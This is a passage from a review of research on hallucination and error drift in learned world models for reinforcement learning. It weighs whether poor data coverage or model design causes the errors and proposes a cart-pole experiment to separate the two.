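- Inter-seed variance measures how much the predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise, with the same past frames and action.

Fast movement raises all three, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of motion in the scene.

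They tested the predictors on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames from the training tasks. They scored each rollout by how many decibels more accurate it was than repeating the last real frame (10 dB means a tenth of the squared pixel error). All three predictors had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this score, so a high predictor value usually meant a poor rollout.

The predictors clearly work, but it is less clear whether this is because they measure coverage. The table gives the AUROC for detecting tasks with each problem. A scene counts as diverging if the rollout is no better than repeating the last frame.

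| Predictor | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokenizer residual | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Flow instability | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The last two rows are the most direct measures of coverage, and they are worse at detecting diverging scenes than anything else in the table. Scene motion detects these scenes about as well as the proposed predictors do. This may be partly an artefact, because repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little moves, and dividing by motion raises the predictors' values in those same scenes. The same effect could explain some of the 0.80 correlation.

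The number of frames is a crude measure because a few thousand may cover almost everything a pendulum can do but very little of a dungeon game. Hansen and Wang have better evidence from four tasks, where they mapped the tokenizer residual against the position of the agent or a key object. The residual was highest where the data were sparse, especially near the edges of the visited area.

### Rebalancing the data and collecting more

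If poor coverage causes hallucination, improving coverage should reduce it. The 20 tasks with the most frames supply 26 per cent of the training data, and the 20 with the fewest supply 0.7 per cent. Hansen and Wang continued training while sampling every task equally often, which raised the share from the 20 tasks with the fewest frames to 10 per cent.

This coverage-aware training improved rollouts by 0.88 dB on average, or about 18 per cent less squared pixel error. The model also became more sensitive to actions, and all three predictors fell.

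Some of the gain may come from the 30,000 extra training steps for each part of the model. Rebalancing only the tokenizer's data gave 0.42 dB, and rebalancing only the transformer's data gave 0.68 dB. If the effects add up, the extra steps would account for 0.22 dB of the gain and rebalancing for the other 0.66 dB. A run with the extra steps and the old sampling would have settled this, but Hansen and Wang don't report one.

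Rebalancing can't add situations that nobody recorded. On the ten unseen tasks, the rebalanced model's rollouts were 12.5 dB worse than repeating the last frame, about the same as before rebalancing. Hansen and Wang therefore collected 50 new trajectories per task in several ways. In the curiosity-driven version, the model simulates candidate action sequences and the agent carries out the one with the highest tokenizer residual, so the new recordings should cover situations the model predicts badly.

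They fine-tuned the model on each set of recordings and used it to plan. A planning score of 1 is the best possible.

| New data for the unseen tasks | Rollout gain over repeating the last frame | Planning score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| No actions | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Curiosity-driven | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
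| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

Acting at random without a model scored 0.118. Fifty curiosity-driven trajectories per task, collected without an expert, brought the score to about 90 per cent of that achieved with expert data.

The rollout column is strong evidence for the data account, since even data from random actions improved the predictions by 15 dB. Most of this improvement depended on fine-tuning the tokenizer. When Hansen and Wang fine-tuned only the transformer on the random data, rollouts stayed 11.3 dB worse than a repeated frame because the model could not represent the scenes. A public tokenizer trained on far more data reconstructed the unseen tasks well without fine-tuning, which also supports the data account.

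The planning scores are harder to interpret. Data from random actions made the rollouts far more accurate but lowered the planning score from 0.276 to 0.228. Hansen and Wang point out that planning depends mostly on the narrow range of states that lead to the goal. The score may also have dropped because the planner starts its search from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, and random actions are poor behaviour to imitate. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so the difference between 0.325 and 0.362 could easily be chance.

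Curiosity is also risky outside a simulator, because an agent that seeks out whatever its model predicts badly might drive a real robot towards a staircase it has never seen.

### Exploring the edge of what the model knows

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, combine data collection with a limit on imagination. The "knowledge boundary" encloses the region where a world model's predictions are reliable. They estimate it by ensemble disagreement, which is the variance among the predictions of five small networks trained alongside DreamerV3 to predict the encoding of the next image.

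When the agent chooses actions, u acts as a bonus:

total reward = task reward + w · u

where w sets how much exploration is worth. The agent therefore visits situations on which the five networks disagree. The bonus shrinks as new data bring the networks into agreement.

The same u then filters the imagined rollouts before the actor and critic learn from them:

1. At each imagined step, keep a running mean and standard deviation of u over recent rollouts.
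2. Flag a state if its u is more than two standard deviations above the mean for that step.
3. Discard the rollout if at least a quarter of its states have a flag.

For example, if the mean at step 10 is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.05, the method flags any state at that step with u above 0.40. It discards a 16-step rollout if four or more of its states are flagged. Each step needs its own threshold because u normally rises with depth, and a single threshold would penalise every rollout for its later steps.

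After 100,000 training steps on a highway task in the CARLA driving simulator, the agent earned a reward of 476 and drove 502 metres, compared with 375 and 391 metres for DreamerV3. On six control tasks where DreamerV3 does much worse from images than from physical measurements, the average score rose from 457 to 608. In CARLA, exploration and filtering each helped alone, and the combination did best.

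However, removing uncertain rollouts did not make the driving noticeably safer. Crash intensity was 3,064, compared with 2,449 for DreamerV3. The difference may only reflect the longer distance driven, since the two agents had almost the same intensity per metre (6.1 and 6.3).

The filter may miss the drift that Berger and colleagues found, in which rollouts return to familiar states and disagreement falls while the error grows. Because the thresholds are relative, the filter would also miss an error that most rollouts share. Liu and colleagues found that u rose with depth on all four of their benchmarks, which seems to contradict the earlier result. But their actor earns a bonus for uncertainty, which rewards it for steering imagined rollouts towards uncertain states, and Berger and colleagues' agent had no such bonus. We can't tell from either result whether Liu and colleagues' filter removes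 the most inaccurate rollouts, because their paper doesn't compare discarded rollouts with reality.

### When the same data give worse predictions

Two results from earlier sections suggest that drift comes from model design, but neither is conclusive. Berger and colleagues suspect that the RSSM's variational design causes the return to familiar states, but they have not tested this. In the friction test by Schäfer and colleagues, a model trained on the full range of friction levels still imagined the same kind of motion on all of them. However, the five initial observations may not have shown the model which friction level it was on.

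*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) provides better evidence because it keeps the training trajectories fixed. Its main example is LeWM, a world model that learns by predicting its own latent states, without rewards or an image decoder. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained one version on camera images and another on the simulator's physical state, using the same 2,000 episodes for both, half from random actions and half from an expert.

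They then ran each model forward under recorded actions and compared its predictions with the encoder states. Their measure is 100 per cent for perfect predictions and zero for predictions no better than the average latent state. These are the results for swinging up a pole on a cart:

| Input to LeWM | Consistency after 10 steps | Reward from planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical state | 100.0% | 757 |
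| Three images | 96.7% | 151 |
| Three images and the true velocities | 99.6% | 178 |

The image-based model predicted less accurately, although its data covered the same physical situations. This is partly because a single image doesn't show velocity, so the model has to infer it from several frames. Supplying the true velocities removed most of the prediction error at 10 steps but hardly improved planning.

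Switching from images to physical states changes both the information and the network, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran a cleaner test. They passed the five numbers that describe the cart and pole through a fixed nonlinear function that mixes them. The function is invertible, so its outputs contain the same information as the original numbers.

Planning with LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three, and its predictions also became less accurate. Neither situations missing from the training data nor information missing from the input can explain this. The learning method had trouble finding a good latent state when the same information was in a more complicated form, and camera images are a very complicated form.

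The data account could still be right if a harder function takes more examples to learn. The 200,000 recorded transitions may be enough for the original numbers but too few for the scrambled ones. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used only one amount of data, so their test doesn't show whether the gap would close with ten times as much. It does show that coverage of physical situations is not enough by itself.

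The DreamerV3 results are weaker evidence about design. After 10 steps, consistency was 95.2 per cent from physical states and 63.8 per cent from images. But each agent collected its own training data, which would have come increasingly from skilled behaviour, and the test used random actions. Poor data coverage could therefore explain part of the error.

### A quadrotor study with evidence for both

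Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026) varied both the data and the model settings in *Flying on Imagination*. They trained DreamerV3-style models to fly a quadrotor past obstacles using depth images, which record distance instead of colour. They trained one model on a single obstacle layout, another on five, and two on continually changing layouts, one with obstacle positions spread evenly over the space and the other with fully random positions.

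They then tried different settings and measured the gap between the worst and best results as a share of the worst loss:

| What varied | Gap in loss |
| --- | --- |
| Size of the discrete latent state | 35–50% |
| Length of training sequences (1.6 to 6.4 seconds) | About 35% |
| Size of the recurrent state and hidden layers | About 20% |
| Random seed | Under 5% |

The sweep shows that similar settings work well in all four environments. It doesn't support the broader conclusion of Zanatta and colleagues that these choices matter far more to model quality than the training environment does, because it tested each model on new recordings from its own kind of environment. The comparison of latent sizes also included a switch from a discrete state to a Gaussian one, so size alone may not explain the gap it found.

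Their other tests show how much the data matter when the environment changes. On fully random layouts, the squared error of imagined depth images was 3.56 for the model trained on five layouts and 1.47 for the model trained on random ones. The same formula gives a gap of 59 per cent, larger than any in the table, though the two kinds of error are not directly comparable.

After reinforcement learning, the policy trained on one layout crashed in 0.5 per cent of episodes in that layout and 44.5 per cent in an unfamiliar layout with ten obstacles. The policy trained on evenly spread positions crashed in 27.0 per cent of episodes in the unfamiliar layout. In a real L-shaped corridor, the single-layout policy failed all three trials, while the other three policies succeeded every time. These results depend on both the model and the policy, so they don't measure drift alone.

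Even so, varying the layouts does not fully solve the problem. The policy trained on five fixed layouts also crashed in 44.5 per cent of the ten-obstacle episodes, so a few extra layouts did not help there.

### Do the two sides disagree?

The studies mostly measure different errors in different models.

| Study | Model | What changed | Error measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hansen and Wang | Dreamer 4 type | Training data | Wrong images over 24 frames |
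| Berger and colleagues | RSSM | Starting states | Growing error over 50 steps |
| Schäfer and colleagues | DreamerV3, without images | Friction | Missing response to a physical change |
| Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider | Mainly LeWM | Form of the input | Wrong latent predictions |
| Zanatta and colleagues | DreamerV3 type, depth images | Data and model settings | Loss, depth error and crashes |

Hansen and Wang show that better data coverage reduces hallucination in one architecture. They didn't compare architectures, so they can't show that design matters less than coverage. Berger and colleagues didn't test whether the RSSM would still return to familiar states if it were trained on more evenly spread data.

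The disagreement is about what drift would remain with plentiful, varied data. In the earlier example of the falling pole, noise led to a fitted growth factor of 0.88 instead of 1.1. A hundred times as much data would make the random error in the fitted factor ten times smaller, but the factor would only settle closer to 0.88, because more data of the same kind can't correct a bias in how the model learns.

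If the model had instead predicted 0.88 because its recordings contained almost no falling poles, recording more falls would move its prediction towards 1.1. Better data would not improve the first model, even though it makes the same error.

The evidence so far favours missing data as the explanation for failures in unfamiliar scenes, such as new tasks and new corridors. It less firmly favours model design as the explanation for errors that grow in familiar scenes. Hansen and Wang's claim that hallucination is primarily a data problem is therefore plausible for the failures they studied, but too broad for drift in general.

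### An experiment that would separate them

A decisive test would vary the data and the architecture independently. The cart-pole task is a good choice because a simulator can start it in any state and several of these studies have already used it. A violation could be defined as the cart coming too close to the end of its track.

1. Record two kinds of camera data. One comes from a skilled policy and mostly shows an upright pole. The other starts from positions, angles and speeds spread evenly over the possible range.
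2. Make each dataset in three sizes, such as 50,000, 200,000 and 800,000 transitions.
3. Train three models of similar size on every dataset: an ordinary RSSM, Becker and Neumann's version that revises past estimates, and a Dreamer 4 type transformer. Don't let any model collect its own data, because a different model would then also mean different data.
4. Give every model the same number of real frames, then replay the same fixed actions for 50 steps. Include starting states that are rare in the skilled data.
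5. Measure the error in physical position and the share of real violations that each model predicts as safe.

With five random seeds, this takes 90 training runs of fairly small models. The invented numbers below show how the position error after 50 steps might look under each explanation.

| | Skilled data | Evenly spread data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If data are the main cause: RSSM | 40 cm | 8 cm |
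| If data are the main cause: transformer | 38 cm | 7 cm |
| If design is the main cause: RSSM | 40 cm | 34 cm |
| If design is the main cause: transformer | 15 cm | 11 cm |

If the RSSM's error on evenly spread data falls from 40 to 20 to 10 centimetres as the dataset grows through the three sizes, more data still helps. If it falls from 40 to 32 to 31, the remaining error probably comes from the design. If all three models level off at a similar error, the cause may be something they share, such as learning from pixels or training mainly on short predictions.

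Friction needs a separate test because a model can't adjust its predictions for something it can't observe. *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026) uses a suitable set-up, in which a robot pushes a box to a target. A hidden weight shifts the box's centre of mass in one condition, and a visible cloth changes the friction along half of the track in the other. Researchers could train a model on many weights and cloths, then vary how many real frames it receives before it starts to imagine.

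Researchers could also give the model the friction value directly, as Schäfer and colleagues propose. If the model's predictions change with this value but not with the friction shown in the images, the model has failed to infer friction from the images. If the predictions don't change with the value either, even though the model trained on every friction level, neither missing data nor a hidden cause is a good explanation, and the fault is probably in how the model learns dynamics.
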